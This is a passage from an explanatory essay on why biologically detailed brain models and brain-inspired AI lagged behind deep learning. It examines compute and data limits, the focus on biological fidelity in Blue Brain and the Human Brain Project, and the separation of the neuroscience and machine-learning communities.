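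## The view that compute and data were lacking

Networks trained with backpropagation became capable after researchers gave them much faster computers and much more data. Researchers never gave LEABRA and related models comparable computing power or data, so perhaps brain-based systems fell behind because nobody ran one at a scale where it could have succeeded.

### The hardware lottery

A research idea can win because it suits the computers and software people already have, even if a rival idea is better. Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*. Her main example is deep learning, which the available hardware held back for decades and later favored. Backpropagation and convolutional networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but training a deep network on the general-purpose processors of the time was too slow to be practical. Those processors handle complicated instructions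 well, but they fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. A neural network mostly needs matrix multiplication, which involves a huge number of simple multiplications and additions.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games, perform the same simple operation on many numbers at once. In the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. Hooker compares two projects that recognised cats. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

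The turning point was the ImageNet competition of 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional network with about 60 million weights. Each system could make five guesses per photograph, and an error meant that all five were wrong. Their entry, which averaged several versions of the network, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Training one version on 1.2 million photographs took five to six days on two GTX 580s, GPUs made for home gaming computers. AlexNet included some newer techniques, but its learning algorithm was the one from 1986. The three correctly predicted that faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would improve their results.

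GPUs run spiking networks inefficiently. A layer that connects each of 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million synapses, and an ordinary network does a million multiplications to pass one image through it. A spiking network might need 100 time steps for the same image, with 1% of the neurons firing at each step. Only those 10 neurons send signals, so each step needs just 10,000 additions, or a million for the whole image. But a GPU works fastest when it treats the layer as a full matrix, which takes 100 million multiplications over the 100 steps, nearly all of them by zero. Skipping the zeros requires jumping around in memory, which GPUs do slowly.

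Hooker mentions brain-like hardware only in passing, among the directions that struggle for funding because they have no immediate commercial use. Her closest parallel is the capsule network, an unusual design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that today's chips, which favour transformers, may hold back alternatives.

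The hardware lottery is a good explanation for the slow progress of large spiking networks, but a poor one for that of biologically grounded systems that don't use spikes. For example, the Hebbian rule SoftHebb trains a convolutional network, a type that runs well on GPUs, but its accuracy on ImageNet was still far below that of backpropagation.

### A lifetime of computation

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) uses the brain's signalling to estimate how much computation a brain-like system would need. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumes that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for the effect of each spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per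 second is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%.

A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying the two gives the computation in a lifetime of learning:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Carlsmith's range runs from 10²² to 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks the largest models may have used more than that. Either way, leading companies can now carry out a training run as large as Carlsmith's central estimate, and probably one at the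 top of his range. Some researchers think brain-like AGI would need far less compute.

The comparison is rough. Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to run a system as capable as a brain and did not consider how to create one. The calculation also leaves out evolution, which Zador argues did much of the brain's learning in advance.

Fidelity is a more serious complication, because the compute required rises steeply with the amount of biological detail in the model. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for emulating a human brain at three levels of detail. The table multiplies each estimate by 10⁹ seconds to get a total number of operations, and its last column shows how long the supercomputer Fugaku would take to perform them. Fugaku cost about $1 billion, and Carlsmith rates it at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

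| What the computer has to do | Operations per second | Operations in 10⁹ seconds | Time on Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's abilities, low end (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ | 10²² | 7 hours |
| Match the brain's abilities, central estimate (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 29 days |
| Match the brain's abilities, high end (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 8 years |
| Emulate a network of spiking neurons (AI Impacts) | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | 79 years |
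| Emulate the electrical behaviour of the cells (AI Impacts) | 10²² | 10³¹ | 800,000 years |
| Emulate the cells' chemistry as well (AI Impacts) | 10²⁵ | 10³⁴ | 800 million years |

Whether compute was lacking depends on what the modeller was trying to build. There was not enough to simulate a whole human brain cell by cell through childhood, and there still isn't. But by about 2020, someone who wanted only the brain's abilities, and knew how to get them, could have rented or bought enough. At Carlsmith's prices, 1,000 GPUs would have cost around $10 million and taken about four months to reach 10²⁴ operations. A large national project could have afforded that, though most university laboratories could not.

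Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute required to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. If that rate had held for five years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would have taken nearly 10³⁰ in 2021. Kaplan makes the stronger claim that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. A brain modeller with an inefficient learning rule could therefore have run out of compute on a machine that was big enough for a more efficient rule.

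Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. As 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curves") explains, companies use a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This supports the view that compute was lacking, because researchers find better algorithms partly by trying many of them at a reasonable size, and few brain modellers had enough compute to do that.

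### A childhood of words

Children hear far less language than language models are trained on. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. Its organisers started from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) contrasts these limits with the trillions used in ordinary training. Alibaba, for example, trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the larger BabyLM limit.

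Small models have done surprisingly well within these limits. The organisers of the first round, in 2023, reported that on the challenge's tests, which concentrate on grammar and basic language understanding, the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 round. A masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words, won the 10-million-word track on standard language tasks. Its makers adjusted which words to hide as training went on. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept both limits for the latest round and added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

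These are still deep learning systems, so their success does little to support the brain-based approach. They also have advantages that children don't, since the rules allow a model to read its text ten times and use unlimited computation. In 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computation tended to score higher. None of these systems comes close to a 12-year-old's general ability.

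*BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently help models learn grammar. If parents' speech isn't unusually good teaching material, the child's advantage probably lies in how children learn, what they are born with, or what they take in besides words.

Lack of data is a weak explanation for why brain models fell behind. A brain can learn from the amount of experience a child gets, so a faithful model of a brain should be able to as well. If it can't, it is missing something the brain has, such as its learning rule or its innate structure. Lack of data may well have held back brain-inspired systems that were not faithful in those respects, as it held back deep learning before ImageNet.

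A child's experience is much richer than text. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and children choose where to look and what to pick up. Spaun's visual input was limited to images of 784 pixels. A brain model confined to a computer might fail because it lacks experience like a child's, but a camera and a robot or simulated body could supply much of it.

### A simulation larger than a cat's cortex

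Some brain modellers did have a very large computer. In November 2009 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation run on Dawn, a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Modha (2009) gives the simulation's size as 1.62 billion spiking neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, which the announcement rounded to 1 billion and 10 trillion. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* reports that a model the size of a cat's cortex needed only 24,576 of those processors. The simulation on the full machine was about 4.5% of the size of the human cortex.

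The cat-scale simulation performed no task. The team stimulated the model with the pattern of the IBM logo and watched activity spread through its layers, much as it does in living tissue. Modha stressed that the model was not learning the logo. Its synapses could change with activity, and its wiring followed statistics from real cat cortex. But Modha wrote that neuroscience could not yet provide "a recipe of how to wire up a cognitive system."

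Dawn could do about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, half of Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain. AlexNet's two GPUs could do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in the five or six days it took to train one network. Three years earlier, Dawn had the capacity to do that many in under an hour. A lack of raw computing power therefore did not keep IBM's model from recognising photographs.

A defender of the compute view can answer that the simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, so a single year of experience would have taken at least a century. This is a fair point about the largest model, but it applies less to the same group's 2007 rat-scale simulation, which had about 56 million neurons and ran only ten times slower than real time. Modha noted that this smaller simulation did not behave like a rat.

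Small animals are an even harder case for the compute view. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) quotes Ben Chandler, who worked on a rival project, as saying that as far as he knew nobody had yet built a synthetic nematode. The best-studied nematode has only 302 neurons, few enough for an ordinary laptop to simulate, but modellers lacked knowledge of how the cells and their connections behave.

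The same article reports that Markram, who later led much better-funded simulations in Europe, called IBM's claims a hoax. Modha had told journalists repeatedly that "cat-scale" referred only to size, and his team deservedly won a prize for high-performance computing. But the team never trained the model to do anything. The result counts against the idea that size and biological detail would produce intelligence on their own, but it provides little evidence about what a network of the same size could do with an effective learning rule.

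### Chips designed for spikes

The IBM simulation was partly preparation for a neuromorphic chip, a type designed to run spiking networks efficiently. These chips store synapses next to the circuits that use them and do most of their work only when a spike arrives. If unsuitable hardware was the main obstacle, they should have made a large difference.

Neuromorphic chips do save energy. IBM's TrueNorth, which Modha's group presented in 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. In a video-recognition test it used about 70 milliwatts, far less than a light bulb. In 2016 Steven Esser and colleagues ran convolutional networks on TrueNorth that came close to the best accuracy of the time on eight image and sound datasets. But TrueNorth cannot learn, so they trained the networks beforehand on conventional hardware, using a version of backpropagation.

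Intel's Loihi, a chip from 2018, can change its own synapses by local rules. A company founded by members of the Spaun group used it to detect a spoken phrase, and Loihi used about a hundredth of the energy per decision that a GPU needed for similar accuracy. The test processed one recording at a time, which is how GPUs are least efficient. Loihi used about a fifth of the energy of a small chip built for conventional networks. Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed the results from Loihi in 2021 and found that standard feedforward deep networks gained little or nothing from it. The large savings, sometimes a factor of a thousand or more, came on particular problems, such as searching for similar items and solving certain optimisation problems.

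SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, connects a million simple processors of the kind found in phones so that neuroscientists can run brain models in real time. In a 2018 comparison on a model of about 80,000 cortical neurons, it had to run 20 times slower than real time to match the accuracy of a conventional supercomputer, and it used about as much energy per synaptic event as the supercomputer did. Its programmers later ran the model in real time with roughly a tenth of the energy.

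Newer systems are much larger. Intel's Hala Point (2024) holds 1.15 billion neurons in a box about the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. IBM's 2009 simulation had about as many neurons but far more synapses. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey (2025) has over two billion neurons. In 2025 researchers also ran a language model with 370 million parameters, adapted from a conventionally trained one, on Loihi 2. They reported that it ran up to three times as fast as a comparable transformer on a small GPU and used about half the energy. Leading language models are thousands of times larger, and companies train them on GPUs and similar chips.

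So far, neuromorphic hardware has made some networks more efficient to run without making brain-based systems much more capable. It has only partly reversed the hardware lottery, because researchers with a new learning rule can use these chips only if the circuits support it. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Most researchers therefore still use a GPU first to test a new idea about how the brain learns.

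## The view that fidelity became the goal

IBM built its cat-scale simulation to match the size and wiring statistics of real cortex, but gave it no task to perform. Other projects with far more money had similar priorities. Their critics say that fidelity, meaning how closely a model matches the measured biology, became the goal, and that nobody had to show what the detail was for. Such a project could meet all its own targets without getting closer to a capable machine.

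### Blue Brain's promises

Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In *The Blue Brain Project*, Markram (2006) argued that neuroscientists had enough data to start building biologically accurate models of the brain. His stated purpose was to understand how the brain works and how it goes wrong. His IBM Blue Gene computer could do 22.8 trillion operations per second. In *Out of the Blue*, Lehrer (2008) describes this as just enough to model a cubic millimetre of rat brain.

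Markram's public forecasts changed quickly. In 2006 he said in Boston University's *Mind over matter* that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime". In July 2009 he told the TED Global conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years". Fildes reports in *Artificial brain '10 years away'* that Markram also said the project would send a hologram to talk at TED if it succeeded.

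Markram's 2009 forecast was of a hologram that could give a talk. That would take a very capable machine, so it is fair to judge the forecast by that standard. By 2011, though, he was describing a more modest facility where scientists would book half a day to test a hypothesis on a simulated brain, and he warned that the public would find it boring.

### Building a piece of rat cortex

Blue Brain's best-known result is the model of about 31,000 neurons that Markram's group published in 2015. It covers roughly 0.3 cubic millimetres of the cortical region that handles touch, in a two-week-old rat.

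The team started with slices of living tissue. They recorded how single neurons responded to injected current, filled the cells with dye and traced their branches. They found 55 types of neuron by shape, and 207 by shape and firing pattern together.

Each model neuron then needed equations. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one voltage for the whole cell. A detailed model divides the cell into many short compartments, each with its own voltage. For compartment j:

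C dVⱼ/dt = Σₖ gₖ(Eₖ − Vⱼ) + Σᵢ (Vᵢ − Vⱼ)/Rᵢⱼ + Iⱼ

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Ion channels of type k are open to a degree gₖ and pull the voltage towards their resting point Eₖ. Current also flows in from each neighbouring compartment i through a resistance Rᵢⱼ, and Iⱼ is the current from synapses. Many channels open and close as the voltage changes, so these equations produce a spike without the artificial threshold and reset of the simpler model. A search program adjusted the density of each channel type until the model cell fired like the recorded one.

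Next, software filled the volume with copies of the traced cells at realistic densities. It found every place where one cell's axon came close enough to another cell's dendrite to form a synapse. This gave far more contacts than real tissue has, so the software deleted contacts until their density along the axons and their number per connected pair matched measurements. About 37 million synapses remained.

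Finally, the team had to set the strengths of the synapses. The model had thousands of types of connection, because each pairing of neuron types counts separately, and experimenters had characterised only a handful. The team inferred general rules from those few and applied them to the rest. Markram still defends this kind of inference. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, published around January 2026, he says that mapping about 1% of the brain is probably enough to predict the other 99%, because the brain is so well organised that each piece constrains many others.

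The finished model reproduced several experiments not used to build it. Some simulated neurons fired in step with their neighbours and others largely ignored them, as in living animals. Changing the simulated calcium level switched the tissue sharply between synchronised and irregular activity. These are successes for a model of tissue. But Christof Koch and Michael Buice of the Allen Institute in Seattle argued in the same year that some of the main results probably didn't depend on so much detail. They proposed adding a mechanism only if a trained observer could detect its effect on a chosen set of measurements. Their test would have limited the detail, but it too measures how closely a model resembles a brain rather than what it can do.

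Blue Brain ended in 2024, after spending 330 million Swiss francs by Markram's account. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes software that can reconstruct mouse brain tissue semi-automatically. The result is an average mouse brain, not a copy of any particular one. The project also left nearly 300 publications and a petabyte of data. In 2025, Markram and his wife, the neuroscientist Kamila Markram, founded the Open Brain Institute to give its tools away.

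### Why a good copy of tissue can do nothing

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights of 2 and −1, and fires when 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero. It fires when only x₁ is active and stays silent when only x₂ is. If the weights are swapped, it fires when only x₂ is active and stays silent when only x₁ is. If the two inputs are equally common, both versions fire equally often, and both have the same set of synaptic strengths. A modeller who matched the firing rate and the range of strengths could have built either one. But if x₁ signals food, x₂ signals a cat and the neuron makes a mouse walk forward, only the original version is useful, because the swapped one makes the mouse walk forward when it detects a cat and not when it detects food.

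The 37 million synapses in the 2015 model had plausible strengths for their type, but nobody had measured which individual synapses were strong and which were weak. In an animal, development and learning determine those strengths.

Even a model that closely matches recorded activity may have the wrong synapses and ion channels. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit that drives part of a crustacean's stomach. Hundreds of thousands of them produced a realistic rhythm, though their synapses and ion channels differed widely. If three neurons allow that many solutions, a match between 31,000 simulated neurons and a set of recordings does not show that the modeller has found the right one.

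Learning could correct wrong synaptic strengths, but the 2015 model left out long-term synaptic changes. Blue Brain researchers later added a plasticity rule to a larger model and studied which synapses changed when they stimulated it. This was useful for studying plasticity, but it did not train the model toward a particular result.

The model also had no body. A rat's touch cortex receives signals from whiskers that the rat moves, and it influences what the rat does next. The simulated tissue received patterns of stimulation but could not act, so none of its activity could count as a mistake.

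Making fidelity the goal also left modellers without a score for judging their changes. Teams in the ImageNet competition could check whether a change to their network lowered its error rate, and drop the change if it didn't. A tissue modeller can always make a model more faithful by adding another channel or cell type but, without a task, has no test to show whether the addition should be removed.

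### The Human Brain Project

Markram's next project, the Human Brain Project, was much larger. In 2013 the European Union chose it as one of two research "flagships" and promised it €1 billion over ten years. Its grant proposal did mention capability. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the proposal's aim of building shared computing infrastructure "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". TOP500's *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing* describes a subproject to provide the machines for cell-level simulations up to the size of a full human brain.

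The project was in trouble within a year. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* recounts how Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large part of the project's cognitive neuroscience in 2014, and a network of 18 laboratories left. That July, more than 150 scientists, and later several hundred, signed an open letter to the European Commission. They said the project was badly managed and had partly strayed from its goals, and asked for an independent review.

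This episode is the best evidence that fidelity had displaced function as the goal. The project hoped to emulate the brain's abilities to perceive, remember and decide, but it had just cut much of the cognitive neuroscience research into them. Markram instead attributed the dispute to funding, and said that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

In February 2015, the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body. A 27-member mediation committee reported the next month. It told the project to set concrete goals it could reach in the time available, to concentrate on fewer activities, and to communicate its mission "clearly and faithfully". It also wanted cognitive and systems neuroscience back in the core programme. After that, the project worked mainly on brain atlases, software and models at several scales. It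 finished in September 2023 without having simulated a whole human brain.

By then it had received €607 million. According to Scientific American, €406 million of that came from the EU, while Pipa and colleagues count all of it as EU funding.

The European Commission published the ten-year assessment in September 2024. Its five authors, outside experts who had followed the project, conclude that the project had a "transformative impact" on several fields, but their detailed findings are more critical. They write that the early work on cognition produced no major breakthroughs, mainly because it failed to use the project's own infrastructure. They also say that the project's virtual brain models "currently lack the capacity to represent functionally meaningful processes such as cognition".

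The assessment also reports that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance indicators, especially those that counted the institutions using its platform or contributing data and models to it. Such counts are sensible measures for a library, but a project can exceed its targets for them without any of its models learning to do anything.

Other scientists were harsher. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist on the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist at Göttingen who left after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and didn't see one. Timothy O'Leary of Cambridge doubted that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the promise of a whole brain helped win the grant but guided the research poorly.

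### The defenders' reply

The project's defenders say the critics are judging it by the wrong goal. Katrin Amunts, its scientific director from 2016, says in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* that the vision was to change how neuroscientists work in an age of digital tools. On that view, the project's main product is EBRAINS, an online platform with data, atlases, simulation software and access to supercomputers. Pipa and colleagues count about 8,500 returning users from nearly 1,500 institutions at the project's end. The Commission granted another €38 million to develop the platform until 2026.

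The human brain atlas is probably the clearest success. Researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, photographed each slice and reassembled the images in three dimensions. The atlas combines data from several brains, so each map gives the probability that a point belongs to a particular area. It now has over 200 of these maps. Scientists used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex.

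The defenders also point to medicine. Drugs don't work for some people with epilepsy, and surgeons have to find the tissue where their seizures begin. To help, Viktor Jirsa's group at Aix-Marseille University builds a model of each patient's brain, using scans to map its regions and the fibres between them. The group gives each region an equation that can produce a seizure, then adjusts the equations until the simulated seizures match recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain. The adjusted model indicates which regions start the seizures. A trial in 11 French hospitals recruited 356 people to test whether this improves surgery, and Pipa and colleagues were still awaiting its results in 2024.

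This is a good answer to the charge that the project produced nothing useful. It is a weaker defence of fidelity, because Jirsa's model has no individual neurons and leaves out nearly all the cellular detail that Blue Brain worked to include. It also has a specific task, and surgeons can check its results by whether the seizures stop. Some of the project's other late models had tasks too, such as recognising objects with a whiskered robot or turning an object in a simulated robotic hand. Those models were not cell-by-cell copies of a brain either.

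A better argument for detail is that nobody knows in advance which details matter. A model needs ion channels before anyone can use it to study a drug that blocks them, as Eliasmith's group did when they simulated tetrodotoxin in Spaun. Data collected without a hypothesis can also prove useful later. John Ngai, who directs the US government's BRAIN Initiative, told Scientific American that big science "is not always about moonshots", especially when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain.

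All this justifies much of the spending as neuroscience, but it doesn't vindicate the 2009 forecast or the hope expressed in the grant proposal of emulating the brain's abilities.

### Larger simulations in 2025 and 2026

Supercomputers have since become far more powerful, and modellers have mostly used them to run bigger or more detailed versions of the same kind of simulation. In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has nearly 10 million neurons, each with hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses. GeekWire reported that Fugaku needed at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, which is fast for such a detailed model. Even so, simulating two months of a mouse's life at that rate would take more than five years.

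The mouse model does not learn. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it in a resting state and presents it as a way to run virtual experiments on diseases such as epilepsy. In that article, Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, says, "God is in the details, so in the biophysically detailed models, I believe." His colleague Anton Arkhipov was more guarded, warning GeekWire that a simulation can run well and still be incomplete or wrong about the brain. He said this one lacked plasticity, neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine) and detailed sensory input.

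*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) used much simpler neurons. It simulated 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons, about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. Its largest run, on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, had 230 million neurons connected at random by 2.6 trillion synapses. The paper calculated from these runs that JUPITER, a newer machine in Germany, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex.

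Futurism's *Computer Brain* described that calculation as though the network had already run on JUPITER. It quotes Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers, as saying large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". That is true of trained networks, but IBM's untrained 2009 simulation had seven times as many neurons as the Leonardo run.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the largest simulation so far, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the numbers in a human brain. They ran it on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. They used brain scans to set how many neurons each small block of tissue received and how likely it was to connect to each other block. They drew the strength of each synapse at random from a bell curve and kept it fixed because, they explain, biologists don't yet know enough about plasticity to set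 its parameters across a whole brain.

One of their methods for saving memory shows the contrast with deep learning clearly. The computer regenerates the synapses from a random seed each time a neuron fires instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the usual amount. The method works only if synapses never change, because a synapse regenerated from a fixed seed cannot keep anything the network has learned.

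The simulation ran at 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 24 times Carlsmith's central estimate of the speed needed to match the brain's abilities with the right software. Feng and colleagues used it to reproduce resting activity in a healthy brain and an epileptic one. In a sample of 5,638 neurons, the epileptic version fired more irregularly. The simulation performed no task, and it is unclear how its speed compares with a living brain's.

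The nearest to an exception is the Digital Brain, which a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai published in 2024. It also had 86 billion neurons, with about half as many synapses, and it could respond to input in a visual task. But the team still mainly tested its fidelity, by measuring how well its activity matched human brain scans.

### How much of the gap this explains

The record of the largest simulations supports the critics. Researchers made these models more faithful to biology, added neurons or increased their speed, and none of these changes required the models to get better at any task.

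This view cannot explain the whole gap, because deep learning won the ImageNet competition in 2012, a year before the Human Brain Project began. Europe could perhaps have spent the €607 million on brain-like systems that learn, but nobody had demonstrated a good enough learning rule for them.

Other biologically grounded systems fell far behind deep learning even though they had tasks: Spaun performed eight, and LEABRA learned several. If Markram's group had tried in 2015 to get their simulated piece of cortex to recognise digits, they would still have needed a solution to credit assignment.

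Since 2018 Markram's company INAIT has been developing what it calls digital brains, with $65 million from its first investors. Markram told The Innovator that INAIT had solved how the brain learns cause and effect, and that this would lead to brain-based AGI. Its first product makes forecasts for banks, energy companies and manufacturers, and he expected a version for robots in early 2027. He gave no test scores in the interview, but forecasting has a clear measure of success, and INAIT's customers will be able to compare its errors with those of ordinary deep learning.

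## The view that the research communities parted

When the Human Brain Project began in 2013, the people who modelled brains and the people who trained deep networks mostly went to different conferences, published in different journals and applied to different funders. In the 1980s they had been one small community. Some researchers think the separation itself held brain-like AI back, because it left few people who knew both the biology and how to make a network perform well.

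### One small field

The people who built the early networks, from Rosenblatt's perceptron onwards, were thinking about brains. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, published the neocognitron, a layered network that recognised shapes. He based it on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. Some of these cells respond to an edge in one exact place, and others respond to it anywhere in a small region. Two years later John Hopfield, a physicist working on biology, showed how a network of simple units could recover a whole memory from a fragment.

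The main AI conference grew out of that work. Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* traces it to a 75-person workshop on Hopfield's model. The first full meeting, called Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, later NeurIPS), drew about 600 people to Denver in November 1987. It opened with talks by Carver Mead on engineering and Terry Sejnowski on biology. The programme chair recalls on Caltech's website that the organisers also appointed a neurobiologist, James Bower, to bring in members of the Society for Neuroscience.

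Hopfield wanted to understand biology, while many of the engineers he inspired wanted to build machines that worked. Bower, who jokes that he was the movement's "pet neurobiologist", writes in a 2024 mailing-list post that Hopfield was "never much interested in the AI implications of his work".

### Separate meetings, journals and funders

In The Transmitter's *The origins of COSYNE*, Zador, who attended NIPS as a graduate student, recalls that by the mid-1990s the conference had turned to pure machine learning and treated neuroscience as an afterthought. Bower had helped start a separate meeting for computational neuroscience in 1992, and Zador started another in Wyoming in 1996. But Zador's main concern was the divide within neuroscience between theorists and experimenters. He had experimenters give most of the talks because he expected theorists to tolerate unfamiliar jargon more readily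 than experimenters would tolerate equations.

Zador's meeting became COSYNE, which had 200 participants in 2004 and more than 1,000 by its twentieth anniversary. Its organisers limit its size. *NIPS 2017 CBMM Review* (Brewer, 2018) reports that NIPS grew from about 5,000 people in 2016 to 8,000 in 2017. In 2024 it had more than 16,000.

Brain modelling and machine learning also differed in their journals and main funders. In *Towards building a neural networks community* (2010), Grossberg looks back on editing *Neural Networks* since its first issue in 1987. Brain modellers gained the *Journal of Computational Neuroscience* in 1994, and machine learning gained the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2000. In the United States, most money for brain research comes from the National Institutes of Health, whose reviewers want to know what a model explains about the brain or its diseases.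 Machine learning relied more on computer science grants, the military and, later, companies. These funders mainly wanted to know whether a system worked.

Citations show a similar separation. Frank, Wang and colleagues tracked AI papers from 1950 onwards in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (2019). Early papers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. The researchers also found that AI research relied less on psychology and cognitive science over time.

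On the neuroscience side, Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, examined about 856,000 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2019. Only 3% mentioned AI in the title or abstract, though the share had reached 10% by the end of that period. Of 886,074 authors, just 5,400 had AI in at least half of their papers. Researchers who worked on AI became increasingly isolated in the co-author network, even as the disciplines they cited became more similar to those cited by other neuroscientists. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) reports that citations of AI papers came from a narrower range of neuroscience topics than citations of other papers.

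These two studies count any neuroscience paper with an AI keyword, including those that only use AI to analyse brain scans. They therefore measure how far AI spread through neuroscience, but not how much AI researchers learned from neuroscience.

### One dataset and one score

Machine learning researchers habitually compared their methods on shared benchmarks, which brain modellers mostly did not do. In a benchmark, the organisers publish a set of training examples, hold back a test set, and give every entry a single score. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised speech recognition research this way from the 1980s, and image recognition researchers did the same with MNIST and ImageNet.

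Groups that share ideas can reduce errors far more than a group working alone. Suppose a system misclassifies 26% of images and each good idea removes a tenth of the remaining errors. A group that works alone and finds two such ideas lowers its error rate to 26% × 0.9² ≈ 21%. If ten groups each find two different ideas and all adopt one another's, the rate falls to 26% × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 3.2%.

Teams in the ImageNet competition made progress by combining methods from different groups. The winning error rate fell from AlexNet's 15.3% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. Microsoft's winning network of 2015 used small filters, which an Oxford group had made popular, and a method from Google for keeping the activity in each layer within a standard range. Microsoft's team didn't need to share anyone's theory of vision to use these methods, only to see that they reduced the error.

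Scores on a shared test can be misleading if everyone tunes their systems to it. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked for this by collecting new test photographs for ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the published scores had been too high. The ranking of the systems barely changed, however, which showed that the progress was real.

Different groups of brain modellers tested their systems against different kinds of data. Spaun's makers used human memory and reasoning tests, while Markram's group used recordings from rat tissue. If Spaun got better at remembering lists, Markram's group could not tell whether the same change would improve their model, and had little reason to care. Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks models on the same measurements, mostly recordings from the visual areas of monkeys. But it scores models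 on how closely they resemble a brain, and many of its leading entries have been deep networks trained with backpropagation.

This helps explain why deep learning improved so quickly after 2012. It explains less convincingly why brain models fell behind, because anyone could download the datasets. Yann LeCun's convolutional network passed 99% accuracy on MNIST in 1998, while Diehl and Cook's spiking network reached only 95% on the same test in 2015. Diehl and Cook had the same benchmark to aim at but no learning rule that could match the convolutional network's score.

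### What AI owes to neuroscience

If the split cost AI a great deal, neuroscience must have had a great deal to offer. Researchers still argue about this.

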